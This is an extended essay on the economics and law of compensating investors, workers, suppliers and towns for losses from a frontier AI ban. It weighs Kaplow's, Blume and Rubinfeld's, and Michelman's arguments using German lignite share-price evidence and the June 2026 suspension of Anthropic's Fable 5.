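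Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to nearly 70,000 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a long list gives little idea of how likely any one risk is. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would prohibit.

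Share prices in September could not have shown whether investors took the bill seriously, because Sanders' office had announced it twenty days early and it was unlikely to pass Congress. The data centre in the earlier example is worth $12 billion if a ban is impossible, $7 billion under a ban, and $11 billion when investors put the chance of a ban at one in five. If the bill raised that chance by one percentage point, the value would fall by $50 million, less than half of one per cent. AI shares often move by more than that in a day for unrelated reasons.

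Calls for a slowdown by the heads of AI companies are even harder to interpret. When a chief executive says that models are becoming dangerously capable, investors have a reason to expect regulation, which pushes the share price down, but also a reason to think the product is more powerful than they had realised, which pushes it up.

There is a further problem, which better data on prices would not solve. If investors expect the state to pay a share g of the loss, the data centre's value before the vote is

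V − p(1 − g)(V − B).

The price is $11 billion whether investors put the chance of a ban at 20% and expect no compensation, or put it at 50% and expect the state to cover three-fifths of the loss. Distinguishing the two cases requires an event that changes investors' expectations of a ban or of compensation, but not both.

### The June 2026 restrictions

The United States came closest to a ban in June 2026, when a government order made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

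Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around the model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June.

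At 1 p.m. the next day, according to the company's side, officials gave Anthropic ninety minutes to take both models down. A formal order under export-control law arrived at 5:21 p.m., barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reasons for the order and apologised to customers, but did not mention any offer of compensation. Herrera and Nolan do not mention one either.

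The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted them at the end of June, and users began to regain access on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic was still a private company with no ordinary share price, but a contract that let traders bet on its value before the flotation fell 3.7%, according to Bitcoinist. A fall of that size from the company's recent valuation of $965 billion would be about $36 billion, but traders had only about $8.6 million in open positions, far too little to show what large investors thought. The forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, reasoning that the company would have to disclose the order as a serious risk, which could delay approval. Yet its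 median forecast of Anthropic's market value ninety days after the flotation rose to $1.09 trillion.

These mild reactions are consistent with investors expecting the government to relent soon, as it did. They provide little evidence of how investors would price a ban with no end date, especially since the order left Anthropic's other models on sale and did not restrict training.

The episode did give investors a reason to expect more intervention. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new models. An investor who relied on that wording would have been wrong ten days later, when the export controls followed. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a wider release. The Center for American Progress's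 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its argument.

### A test on German power companies

Evidence from a dispute over coal in Germany comes much closer to separating the two beliefs. In *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations*, Sen and von Schickfus (2019) followed power companies' share prices between March and September 2015, while the government was deciding how to cut emissions from lignite, a soft brown coal.

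In March the economy ministry proposed a levy of up to €20 a tonne on carbon dioxide that older generating units emitted above a set limit. It offered no compensation. Sen and von Schickfus calculate that the levy would have cost RWE, the most lignite-dependent of the listed companies, about 18% of its profits.

After protests, ministers took up a trade union's idea of paying owners to keep plants idle as a reserve. On 2 July the governing coalition agreed to do this with 2.7 gigawatts, about 13% of lignite capacity, before closing the plants permanently. The owners would receive €1.61 billion.

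On 14 August the press reported that the German parliament's research service thought the payment might break European Union rules on state aid. On 14 September the European Commission announced that it was considering a formal procedure.

To measure the reactions, Sen and von Schickfus used the ninety trading days before each announcement to estimate how a company's shares normally moved with the German stock market. They then added up the differences between actual and predicted returns over the five days centred on the announcement. The table shows the averages for each stage.

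| Stage in 2015 | RWE | E.ON |
|---|---|---|
| Levy without compensation | +1.2% | +1.1% |
| Closure with compensation | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Legal doubt about the compensation | −10.2% | −7.2% |

Only the falls in the bottom row are statistically distinguishable from zero. Investors who had not expected plant closures would have sold in March, and those who had expected closures without payment would have bought in early summer, when the payment appeared. Investors who had expected both would have had no reason to trade until someone threatened the payment. The flat share prices in March don't mean that everyone already knew about the levy, because trading in electricity futures jumped when the press first reported it.

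The size of the final fall is more doubtful. RWE had published disappointing earnings the day before the August report, and its August fall is much smaller once Sen and von Schickfus account for them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a few days in September. On 10 September, within the same five-day window, the press reported a study finding that power companies had set aside too little money to dismantle their nuclear plants and dispose of the waste.

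Sen and von Schickfus check for this by comparing the two companies with EnBW, which had nuclear plants but no lignite plants old enough for the levy. Its shares did not fall significantly. But public bodies own nearly all of EnBW's shares, so few are traded and the price is a poor measure of how investors react to bad news.

It is also odd that E.ON's shares fell 22% in the September window while RWE's fell 15%, since older lignite plants made up only 8% of E.ON's capacity and 31% of RWE's. The reserve would not have paid E.ON anything. RWE lost about €2 billion of market value, more than the reserve would have paid all the owners together. Sen and von Schickfus suggest that investors feared a return of the uncompensated levy and disliked the uncertainty. That may be right, but the nuclear bill probably explains part of the fall too. The study is decent evidence that investors expected payment,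 but it doesn't reliably show how much they thought the payment was worth.

If AI share prices barely move after someone proposes a ban without compensation, investors may still think a ban is possible but expect to be paid. The Sanders and Casar bill, like the March levy, offers no compensation. A later version with a compensation clause would reveal more about what investors expect. If AI shares rose when legislators added the clause, investors probably had not expected compensation.

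AI investors may not share the German investors' confidence that they would be paid. In Germany, a union was fighting for the plants, the compensation was small for a national government, and a delay of a few months did little harm. AI investors have seen the US government shut down a leading product in an afternoon without announcing any payment, and compensation for a frontier ban could be hundreds of times larger than in Germany.

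### Why investors may not believe a refusal

Suppose a government announces that it will never help people who build on flood plains. If people believe this, few will build there. But once a flood has ruined the houses that were built, it is too late to discourage their owners from building them, and paying would relieve real hardship, so the government pays.

If the government makes each decision separately, it does best to promise no payment before people build and then to pay them after the ban. But people can work this out in advance, so they ignore the promise. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the government will later have good reason to abandon it. Kaplow recognises this problem, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had explored in 1977, and presumes that no government could keep fooling people this way. He thinks a government could still commit itself to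 a consistent policy, because laws change often enough for it to build a reputation.

A ban could include a clause that rules out compensation, but a later Congress could vote for the money anyway. The more good the payment would do at that point, the more likely Congress would be to approve it. A family that has lost its home needs help badly, but a pension fund with a small stake in an AI company can absorb the loss. A government therefore has less reason to relent in the fund's case, and its refusal is easier to believe. It would be tempted to pay mainly the people and firms that the loss could ruin.

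### Whether AI companies are too big to refuse

Sen and von Schickfus argue that governments may see energy companies as too big to fail, and they describe compensation as "almost a self-fulfilling prophecy". If investors expect it, the government may have to provide it to avoid a larger economic shock.

Lenders who expect compensation may lend more, and so lose more if the state refuses to pay. Suppose a data centre is worth $12 billion without a ban and $7 billion with one. A lender who is certain that the state will cover the whole loss could safely lend $10 billion against it, while a lender who expects no compensation would be wise to stop at $7 billion. If a ban passes and the state refuses to pay, the first lender can lose $3 billion and the second loses nothing. Across an industry, the same refusal could set off a banking crisis if lenders had expected payment, but cause little trouble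 if they had not.

AI companies have made financial commitments so large that they could tempt a government to step in. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion on hand. The company presumably plans to pay most of the difference from future revenue, much of it from models that a ban would prevent. If it could not pay, its suppliers and their lenders would share the loss. Fortune (2026) reported in June that more than half of Amazon's record profits in one recent quarter were due to Anthropic.

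In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five leading AI companies and that others would replace any that failed. This is a good argument for letting a company lose to its competitors, but it doesn't apply to a ban, which would affect all of the companies at once.

Even so, the government could protect the financial system without paying shareholders. It could lend to troubled banks or guarantee certain contracts, and let AI shares fall. A refusal to compensate shareholders is therefore more believable than a refusal to rescue creditors. Kaplow's concern still partly applies, because creditors who expect a rescue will lend more cheaply, and developers can use the cheap debt to build extra data centres.

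Larger losses are also harder to compensate in full. If a ban destroyed $1 trillion of value, covering even half of it would cost $500 billion. Investors might reasonably expect a government to promise such a sum under pressure and then pay much less.

### What one payment would teach

Kaplow objects to compensation because of how it affects people who have yet to invest. If a ban is permanent, however, nobody will lawfully build another data centre for frontier training, and a payment that no investor expected could not have influenced decisions to build the existing ones. Such a payment could distort incentives only by changing what investors expect from other laws.

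Kaplow accepts that if a government never announced the best long-run policy, applying it after the event is not necessarily right. The government then has to ask whether refusing compensation now would help it establish the reputation it wants.

AI companies would have reason to notice whether a government compensates them for a ban, because later laws would affect them too. The Sanders and Casar bill would follow the pause with charters and approvals, and each new condition could reduce the value of an investment. A government might also lower the limit that separates permitted AI from the frontier. If it had paid for the first restriction, developers of permitted AI could expect payment for the next, and would build with less regard for that risk.

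Investors in other industries would look at why the government had paid. If it seemed to have paid because AI companies' debts threatened the banks, investors would learn to favor companies that grow large and borrow heavily. They might dismiss a payment as a response to a unique emergency, but a refusal would be difficult to dismiss. A government that had refused to compensate the most valuable companies in the country would be more believable when it refused smaller ones.

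In a footnote, Kaplow describes a way to change policy without surprising people who had counted on relief. The government would immediately announce that it will never again pay for transition losses, and would compensate investors only for the loss that this announcement causes. It would also tax any gains from the announcement. Investors who had expected full compensation would value the data centre at $12 billion. If they believed the announcement and thought a ban had a one-in-five chance of happening, its value would fall to $11 billion, and the government would pay them $1 billion. That equals the expected cost of the old promise, which was a one-in-five chance of paying $5 billion. Anyone who built afterwards would bear the full risk of a ban.

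Kaplow proposes the scheme on the condition that the government can credibly commit. The payment itself might weaken that commitment, because investors would have just seen the government compensate people for a policy change.

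## Compensation as insurance: Blume and Rubinfeld

Kaplow would leave investors with the risk of a ban, and he thinks they can cope by buying insurance or spreading their money over many companies. But in *Compensation for Takings* (1984), a *California Law Review* article about land that the state seizes or regulates, the economists Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld argued that owners dislike risk and nobody will sell them insurance against these actions, so compensation may have to take its place.

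### Taxes as premiums

A house fire is unlikely but would ruin most families, so they buy insurance. A family whose home may lie in the path of a future road also faces a small chance of a heavy loss. *Uncompensated Takings*, a later article in the *Texas Law Review*, traces the idea of compensation as insurance to Blume and Rubinfeld. On this view, the taxes that fund compensation are the premium, and the payment for the land is the insurance payout.

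Blume and Rubinfeld wrote that this cover "is not available because of market failure" from private insurers. They gave two explanations, moral hazard and adverse selection, which Masur and Nash later examined in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* (2010). Adverse selection arises when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. If everyone pays the same price, the people most at risk buy the most cover. The insurer then loses money and raises the price, and the safer customers leave. Masur and Nash quote an example from the economists William Fischel and Perry Shapiro, in which a planner tips off landowners about a coming project so that they will insure their land and stop opposing him.

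Without insurance, risk-averse owners may invest too little. A farmer might not drain a field for fear of losing it, even though drainage would be profitable on average. Compensation would remove that fear. Kaplow agrees that promising compensation makes owners invest more, but he thinks they would have invested about the right amount without it.

Blume and Rubinfeld did not want the state to pay everyone, because compensation costs money to administer and can still encourage people to overbuild. Miceli and Segerson (1998), in *Takings*, sum up the insurance case as supporting payment only when owners are very risk-averse and their losses are large.

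### What a risk costs

The cost of bearing a risk is the risk premium, the amount a risk-averse person would give up, on average, to replace an uncertain sum with a certain one. It depends on how much more the person values an extra dollar when poor than when rich. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to wellbeing, whether from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $1 million to $2 million.

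Take someone who has 100 and faces a 0.4 chance of losing L. On average they will end up with 100 − 0.4L. With logarithmic utility, they would be equally happy with a certain sum of

100^0.6 × (100 − L)^0.4.

The risk premium is the difference between a person's average outcome and the certain amount they would accept instead. Suppose an engineer has all her wealth of 100 in shares of the AI company she works for, and a ban would cut their value by three-quarters, so she would lose 75. Given the chance of a ban, her average outcome is 70, but she would accept 57.4 for certain instead, so her risk premium is about 12.6. A shareholder with only 3 of his 100 in the same company would lose 2.25, and his risk premium is about 0.006.

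| Person with wealth of 100 | Loss under a ban | Average loss | Risk premium | Risk premium per dollar of average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with everything in one AI company | 75 | 30 | 12.6 | 42 cents |
| Diversified shareholder, if only that company falls | 2.25 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.7 cents |
| Diversified shareholder, if the whole market falls | 20 | 8 | 0.54 | 6.7 cents |

The engineer's loss is 33 times the diversified shareholder's, but her risk premium is about 2,000 times his. For small losses, the premium grows roughly with the square of the loss, so spreading a loss across many people greatly reduces the total premium. If 33 shareholders like him shared her loss, their risk premiums would add up to 0.2.

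A loss therefore counts as large when it takes a big share of somebody's wealth. The engineer's risk premium on the same possible loss of 75 would be 2.6 if she had started with 300, and 0.7 if she had started with 1,000. A ban could reduce the value of the stock market by a trillion dollars and still impose less risk per dollar lost than the closure of a small family firm.

The calculation doesn't favour poor people, though. Under logarithmic utility, the risk premium for a given proportional risk rises in line with wealth, so a founder with $20 billion who might lose three-quarters of it has a risk premium of $2.5 billion. Protecting a cleaner's savings ahead of a founder's fortune needs a further reason, such as concern about hardship.

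Insurance at a fair price would remove the whole risk premium. Let w be a person's wealth, L the possible loss and p its probability. If they buy cover of C for a premium of pC, their expected utility is

(1 − p)U(w − pC) + pU(w − L + C − pC).

This is highest when an extra dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the ban passes, which means their wealth must be equal in both cases. They therefore buy full cover, C = L. The engineer would pay a premium of 30 and have 70 left whether or not the ban passed.

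Half cover would achieve most of this. If she paid 15 and received 37.5 after a ban, her risk premium would fall by nearly four-fifths, from 12.6 to about 2.7. In Kaplow's data centre example, the first half of compensation caused less than half of the waste. Both calculations support partial over full compensation for someone in her position.

### Whether the protection is worth the overbuilding

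The data centre example, with the same returns and 0.4 chance of a ban, can also show when Blume and Rubinfeld's argument outweighs Kaplow's. Diversified owners care almost entirely about the average return, but suppose a founder with $20 billion and logarithmic utility has to finance the data centre alone. Whoever owns it also pays a fixed tax equal to the average cost of any compensation.

In the table, "worth" means the certain profit that the owners would consider just as good as the gamble.

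| | Diversified owners build ($ billion) | Worth to them ($ billion) | Lone founder builds ($ billion) | Worth to the founder ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 15 | 6.75 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| Full compensation | 20 | 6.0 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Private insurance at a fair price | 15 | 6.75 | 15 | 6.75 |

Diversified owners and the founder both do best when an insurer can see the size of the data centre and charges more for a bigger one. Without such an insurer, compensation harms the diversified owners and nearly doubles what the project is worth to the founder. The founder builds too much with compensation and barely half the right amount without it.

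Kaplow objects that taxes, unlike premiums, don't rise with the risk. The founder in the example pays the same tax whether they build 8 or 20. Taxpayers with no connection to AI would also help pay for the compensation.

His objection becomes much stronger if frontier training endangers other people. Suppose, as before, that each dollar invested does an average of 30 cents of harm to others. With compensation, the project is worth $6 billion to the founder but does $6 billion of harm, so the net gain is zero. Without compensation, it is worth $3.3 billion to the founder and does $2.4 billion of harm, so there is a net gain. Once this harm is counted, the best level of investment is $10 billion, and fear of a ban keeps the founder fairly close to it.

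A government that bans frontier training because it is dangerous has little reason to regret that the risk of a ban made developers cautious. The insurance argument is therefore weak for people who decide how much frontier capacity to build, even if all their money is in it. It is stronger for people, such as engineers, who would lose heavily but have little influence over that decision. Compensating engineers might lead them to accept more of their pay in shares, which would make hiring a little cheaper for developers, but this would distort decisions much less than promising to refund the cost of a data centre.

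### Why nobody sells cover against a ban

Masur and Nash found in 2010 that the United States had no meaningful market for insurance against regulation. Insurers did not offer it at all, so a company had to carry the risk itself or lobby against the law.

American companies can insure their foreign assets against seizure by a host government, but the policies distinguish seizure from ordinary regulation. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, part of the World Bank Group, excludes non-discriminatory measures of general application that governments normally take to regulate their economies. A frontier AI ban that applied to every developer would probably fall under such an exclusion. Ordinary liability insurance, with or without an AI exclusion, would not help either, because it covers claims by people whom a product has harmed, not the developer's own losses from a ban.

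Masur and Nash doubt that moral hazard explains the gap. An insurer could promise a fixed sum, such as $10 million if Congress enacts a carbon tax, which would give the company no reason to overbuild.

A company with such a policy might stop lobbying against the law, or even lobby for it if its competitors had less cover. Masur and Nash suggest that the contract could forbid the company to lobby or take a public position, and that the insurer could do any lobbying itself. AI developers would find this clause hard to accept, since their executives often talk about regulation and some have called for a slowdown. A developer can also make a ban more likely without lobbying, by training a model that frightens people. An insurer could hardly forbid this, because such research is the developer's business.

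Masur and Nash also think that adverse selection is mainly a problem for local land seizures. Residents hear about a planned road at town meetings that a national insurer does not attend, but Congress makes federal law largely in public, where insurers can follow it. This is a fair point for most industries, but Kaplow's concession that a company may know best whether its product will be banned seems more accurate for frontier AI.

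Insurers must also avoid risks that hit all their customers at once. A hurricane, unlike a typical house fire, can destroy thousands of homes in the same week. Masur and Nash reply that an insurer could take small slices of many regulatory risks, such as the regulation of one chemical in California and of a workplace practice in North Carolina. Each rule would affect only part of a company's business. A frontier ban doesn't suit this strategy well, because it would hit every leading developer on the same day and might destroy most of some developers' value.

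Masur and Nash blame the gap mainly on the difficulty of setting a price. A car insurer has records of thousands of accidents and can assume that next year's drivers will resemble this year's. Federal agencies issue only about a thousand regulations a year, and one rule is little help in predicting the next. After setting a new limit on arsenic in drinking water, a regulator might soon tighten it, relax it, or leave it alone for decades. An insurer would have to forecast politics, which few people at insurance companies can do. Masur and Nash consider ways to make government more predictable, such as binding agencies to agendas they publish in advance, but expect only marginal gains.

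There are even fewer records for AI. The closest American precedent for a frontier ban is the June 2026 order against Anthropic, and one case is too little for an actuary to estimate the risk reliably.

The state can pay after the event without estimating the odds, so it doesn't need to solve this problem. Kades (1994), in *Avoiding Takings “Accidents”*, defends the insurance view partly by arguing that the government has a monopoly over information about possible takings. This is convincing for a highway that an agency has already mapped, but less so for a frontier ban, because the officials in office when a company builds a data centre may have no idea what a Congress elected four years later will do.

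Masur and Nash say explicitly that even a complete lack of private insurance does not oblige the state to pay. The risk may be too small for the owners to need insurance, depending on who they are.

### Who could bear the loss

Kaplow argues that diversification largely makes up for the missing insurance market. He notes that investors usually diversify instead of insuring, perhaps partly because of the cost of writing a separate contract for every possible change in the law. He also concedes that nearly full compensation may often have been efficient when the United States adopted its constitutional rule on compensation, because insurance and financial markets were so undeveloped.

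Blume and Rubinfeld's own work partly supports him. In their companion paper with Perry Shapiro, they found that their results were essentially unchanged when consumers were risk-averse and firms were risk-neutral. Risk aversion therefore does not automatically justify compensation, because it matters who bears the risk.

**Public shareholders and pension funds** hold much of the exposure and generally need insurance least. Most people who own shares in AI companies through a broad fund also own shares in banks, food producers and hospitals. If a ban affected only one or a few companies, these investors would be in a similar position to the diversified shareholder in the table. An exception would be a retiree who put all her savings into Anthropic at the flotation, but she could have reduced her risk by buying a fund.

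Masur and Nash point out that companies may be too cautious even when their shareholders are not, because executives can't diversify their careers and so may avoid risks that would benefit shareholders on average. If this were happening in AI, insurance might encourage worthwhile investment. But the big technology companies' spending plans for 2026 show little sign of such caution. Blume and Rubinfeld's worry about underinvestment might apply to a smaller developer, but it does not fit the largest companies.

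**Lenders** are harder to assess. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. These companies have large businesses that a frontier ban would not affect, and bondholders are paid before shareholders. A private lender to a single data centre has much less protection if its only tenant trains frontier models. But professional lenders can limit how much they lend to one borrower and charge interest that reflects the risk. These protections are weaker for a lender whose apparently separate loans all depend on the same few AI companies.

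**Employees** come closest to the people Blume and Rubinfeld had in mind. Many AI workers have unvested shares, which they will receive only if they stay with their employer for a set time. They can't sell these shares to buy something safer. A ban might cut the value of the shares and end the job at the same time, in which case the worker could lose the unvested shares altogether. Companies also commonly forbid staff to bet against their employer's stock, so they can't hedge in the usual ways.

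Their position is not always as bad as the engineer's in the example. A well-paid programmer can often find work in permitted AI, and future earnings are wealth that the example leaves out. If the engineer's prospects elsewhere were worth another 200, the loss of 75 would carry a risk premium of 2.6 instead of 12.6. Prospects are worse for a specialist whose skills are useful only in very large training runs, or a worker whose right to stay in the country depends on the job.

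**Suppliers** vary even more. A listed chipmaker may lose a lot of revenue, but its shareholders can diversify. The owner of a private firm that fits cooling systems may have mortgaged a house to hire staff for one data centre, and had no say in whether the customer trained frontier models or ran ordinary cloud services. Insurance would protect the owner from a risk that would barely affect the chipmaker's shareholders, even though the chipmaker's loss might be ten thousand times as large.

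**Towns** can't spread their risk across locations. A town that borrows to build roads and a water main for a data centre campus must repay the debt even if the campus closes. If it does close, residents may lose jobs, tax revenue and some of the value of their homes at the same time. A town could have asked the developer for a guarantee before borrowing, and the prospect of federal compensation might tempt it to offer the next developer more generous terms. But most residents did not negotiate the deal, and no fund lets them exchange part of their home's value for a share of homes in other states.

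### When everyone loses at once

Diversification fails if a ban pulls down the whole market. In the table, the shareholder's risk premium is nearly ninety times as high if he loses 20 instead of 2.25. He still bears much less risk than the engineer, but he can no longer reduce it by adding companies to his portfolio.

The Bank of England's warning about AI financing is a reason to take this case seriously. Its Financial Stability Report described that financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one place more likely to spread to others. Amazon, for example, owns part of Anthropic and also sells it computing power. If a ban reduced Anthropic's income, Amazon could lose money on both its shares and its sales, and an investor who held both companies would be less diversified than they appeared. The Bank was warning about disappointing profits and heavy borrowing,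 but a ban could cause losses to spread in the same way.

Kaplow replies that the government is, in principle, no better placed than financial markets to absorb a risk that affects the whole economy. Suppose every citizen has 100 and loses 20. A government that pays each of them 20 must eventually tax each of them 20, which leaves nobody better off. Fire insurance works because most houses do not burn, so their owners' premiums can cover the losses of those whose houses do.

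Compensation could even increase the total cost of the risk, because some citizens are wealthier than others. Suppose one person has 100 and may lose 20 in the stock market, while two others have 25 each and own no shares. If the state covers the loss by taxing the two poorer people 10 each, the combined risk premium rises from 0.54 to about 1.24. A tax on wealthier people who own few AI shares would do better, but the advantage would come from the choice of taxpayers, not from the state's involvement.

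Unlike insurers, the government can borrow the money and collect it from taxpayers over several decades. It can therefore make people who are not yet born share the loss, even though they can't sell insurance to today's shareholders. Whether the government should do this is less clear, since a ban would probably leave future taxpayers with less income from AI than they would have had without one. The first claims would also arrive just as tax receipts from AI companies were falling.

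Sterk, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal* about losses to landowners, is more optimistic about markets. He argues that newer financial instruments should give insurers enough capital to survive many claims at once. Insurance may still be hard to find where reliable data is missing, as it is for pandemics, economic crises and a frontier ban. He considers government help plausible if a failure to compensate would damage the wider economy, or if the government played a significant part in causing the losses.

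The government could prevent damage to the economy by supporting the banks directly, without paying shareholders. If the government's part in causing the losses were enough by itself to justify compensation, it would justify compensating every transition loss, including those from a small change in the tax code. Sterk thinks the case for help is limited.

### Whether compensation is really insurance

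Some people who favour compensation reject the insurance argument. *Uncompensated Takings* holds that paying for seized land differs from insuring it because of the relationship between the people involved. An insurer pays for losses it did not cause, such as a fire, whereas a community that takes a family's land has deliberately made the family give something up. On this view, justice requires the community to pay the family, even if the family could have bought insurance elsewhere.

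Blume and Rubinfeld also argue that, although owners who expect compensation may build too much, the total waste is likely to be negligible. This is plausible for ordinary land, since most owners face a tiny risk of seizure and would not change their plans because of it. The argument is weaker for an AI developer that puts the chance of a ban at 20 or 40 per cent and is deciding how to spend billions.

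The argument from justice also does not extend easily to a frontier ban. *Uncompensated Takings* does not claim that the government must pay for every cost of a legal transition. A ban would stop developers from using their chips for certain work but would not give the chips to the public, so developers seeking compensation would have to show that the ban resembled a seizure more than an ordinary regulation.

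However, Masur and Nash note, citing Fischel and Shapiro, that insurance against takings would not cover the bad feeling towards government that a taking leaves behind. Even if a private insurer paid the cooling contractor's claim in full, he might remain just as angry with the government that closed his customer's site.

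## Demoralization costs: Michelman's test

A contractor who loses his main customer to a ban may stay angry with the government even after an insurer has paid his claim. Michelman's *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967) bases a theory of compensation on such anger and what it might lead people to do. The paper is mostly about land, but its test can apply to any law that leaves some people much worse off than others.

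### Three quantities

Efficiency gains, E, are a measure's benefits minus its losses. Michelman counts the benefits as what the winners would pay to get the measure, and the losses as what the losers would demand to accept it. For a frontier AI ban, E would include the value people place on avoiding a catastrophe, minus the profits, wages and products lost to the ban.

Demoralization costs, D, have two parts. The first is the sum of money that would offset the distress losers and their sympathisers feel on learning that the government will not pay. The second is the future production lost because these people, or onlookers who fear the same treatment, lose the will to work and invest or cause unrest.

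Settlement costs, S, are the time, effort and resources needed to settle claims well enough to prevent demoralization. The payments themselves do not count, because they only move money from taxpayers to claimants.

A government that imposes an arbitrary loss has to bear either D or S. It should pay compensation if D exceeds S, and it should adopt the measure only if E exceeds the smaller of the two.

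| E | D | S | What the government should do | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 50 | Adopt the measure and pay nothing | 70 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | Adopt the measure and pay | 80 |
| 100 | 120 | 150 | Leave the law as it is | 0 |

The measure in the bottom row would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But resentment would turn its gain of 100 into a loss of 20, and settling the claims would turn it into a loss of 50. If settlement cost only 60, the government should adopt the measure and pay, because the measure would then produce a net gain of 40 instead of the loss of 20 it would cause without compensation.

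Miceli and Segerson, citing a 1988 article by William Fischel and Perry Shapiro, place this rule between two standard definitions of an efficient change. The stricter one, named after Vilfredo Pareto, requires that a change leave nobody worse off, which rules out the top row because the losers get nothing. The looser one, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, requires only that the winners could in theory compensate the losers, which allows the bottom row.

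### Why a law might hurt more than an earthquake

Governments do not promise to compensate every loss from earthquakes or disease. Michelman reasons that if they pay for losses from their own decisions in order to prevent demoralization, they must be assuming that those losses discourage people more than accidents do. He argues that people can adjust to random misfortune by insuring themselves or saving, whereas a majority chooses whom to burden, and people who fear that choice stay anxious and put effort into protecting themselves from it. He does not claim to have evidence for this account of human behaviour.

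Michelman's reason for paying compensation differs from Blume and Rubinfeld's. Their risk-averse engineer dislikes the chance of losing most of her savings, and would dislike it just as much if the threat came from a rival's invention. For Michelman, it matters that other people decided to impose the loss on her. His view also conflicts with Kaplow's premise that, to an investor, a ban is like a flood.

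In Michelman's view, an unpaid loss is more demoralizing when it is large and unlike anything the losers' neighbours bear, and when the government could easily have paid. If the measure's benefits are doubtful, people may also suspect that it is an excuse to move wealth from one group to another. A burden is easier to accept if many people share it or if it brings something in return, as when every homeowner in a district has to obey the same limit on building. Losers also have less reason to feel exploited if they had enough political influence to win concessions.

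Michelman adds that people may mind losing a distinct possession more than an equal fall in their total wealth. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled for a coal company that owned only the right to mine beneath some land, after a law had stopped it from mining there. The law left the company with nothing of consequence, whereas a homeowner whose property fell in value would still have the house. By this reasoning, a company that had to delete its best model under the Sanders and Casar bill would feel the loss more sharply than one that had to switch a data centre from training to inference, or than a shareholder whose shares fell in value. Michelman thought this assumption about people's feelings was open to doubt.

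### Which lost investment counts

A frontier AI ban is meant to stop investment in frontier AI, so the end of that investment is not a demoralization cost. Counting it as one would also subtract the same loss twice, because E already accounts for the products people would give up.

The relevant investment is in things the government still wants, such as permitted AI, medicine and energy. A company that makes software for reading X-rays might fear that its product will be banned next. A drug developer that needs ten years to bring a treatment to market might worry more about what a later Congress could outlaw. Fischel (1996), in *The Political Economy of Just Compensation*, calls the results of such anxiety "precautionary costs" and the losers' own distress "disappointment costs".

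Anxiety can also make people invest too early. Fischel describes owners who see the government restrict a neighbour's empty land and rush to build on their own land before the rules reach them, even if nobody wants the buildings yet. After a ban, a developer of permitted AI might hurry to train a model just below the limit for fear that the limit will fall.

To find the demoralization cost, one would have to compare investment after an uncompensated ban with investment after the same ban with compensation. This comparison separates the effect of refusing to pay from the effect of the ban itself. A ban could help permitted AI by making chips and engineers cheaper and by removing the threat that a general model will replace every narrow tool. Investment in permitted AI might therefore rise even if the government paid nobody.

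Even that difference would include some worthwhile caution. If the government may later have good reason to lower the limit, Kaplow would want developers of permitted AI to take that into account. The waste would come from fear that exceeds the actual risk, and from money companies spend on lobbying or moving abroad to protect themselves.

Michelman gives a reason to think such fear need not spread far. In the United States, people build along navigable rivers and buy liquor licences even though they know the government may make their investment worthless without compensating them. He concludes that a society can leave a narrow class of investments unprotected without discouraging the rest, provided everyone can see where the class ends.

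The two proposals for a ban differ in whether a developer can tell in advance that a model will be lawful. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a developer can count the operations in a training run before starting it and know whether it is within the limit. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a model becomes unlawful if it shows certain capabilities, which a developer may not discover until it has paid to train it. An uncompensated ban like the one in the bill would probably frighten more developers of permitted AI.

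### Would a ban single out AI companies?

Fischel uses smoke to show why the number of losers matters. When a law makes only a few property owners stop producing smoke, they bear a burden their neighbours don't, and they may suspect that the government chose them because they were weak. When nearly everybody has to stop, avoiding smoke becomes normal behaviour and few people feel wronged. A ban that fell on a handful of AI developers would be more like the first case.

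But these developers include some of the most valuable companies in the world, and they can afford to lobby hard. If Congress passed a ban over their opposition, they could not plausibly blame their defeat on a lack of influence. An engineer or a small supplier would have a better case for feeling powerless. The developers' shareholders include millions of people with pension funds, so the financial loss would be widely shared.

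Investors would also get something in return if the ban prevented a catastrophe, since they and their families would be safer. This would comfort only those who believed in the danger. An investor who thought frontier training was safe would see a heavy loss with no benefit, and might suspect that the ban's supporters simply wanted to hurt rich companies.

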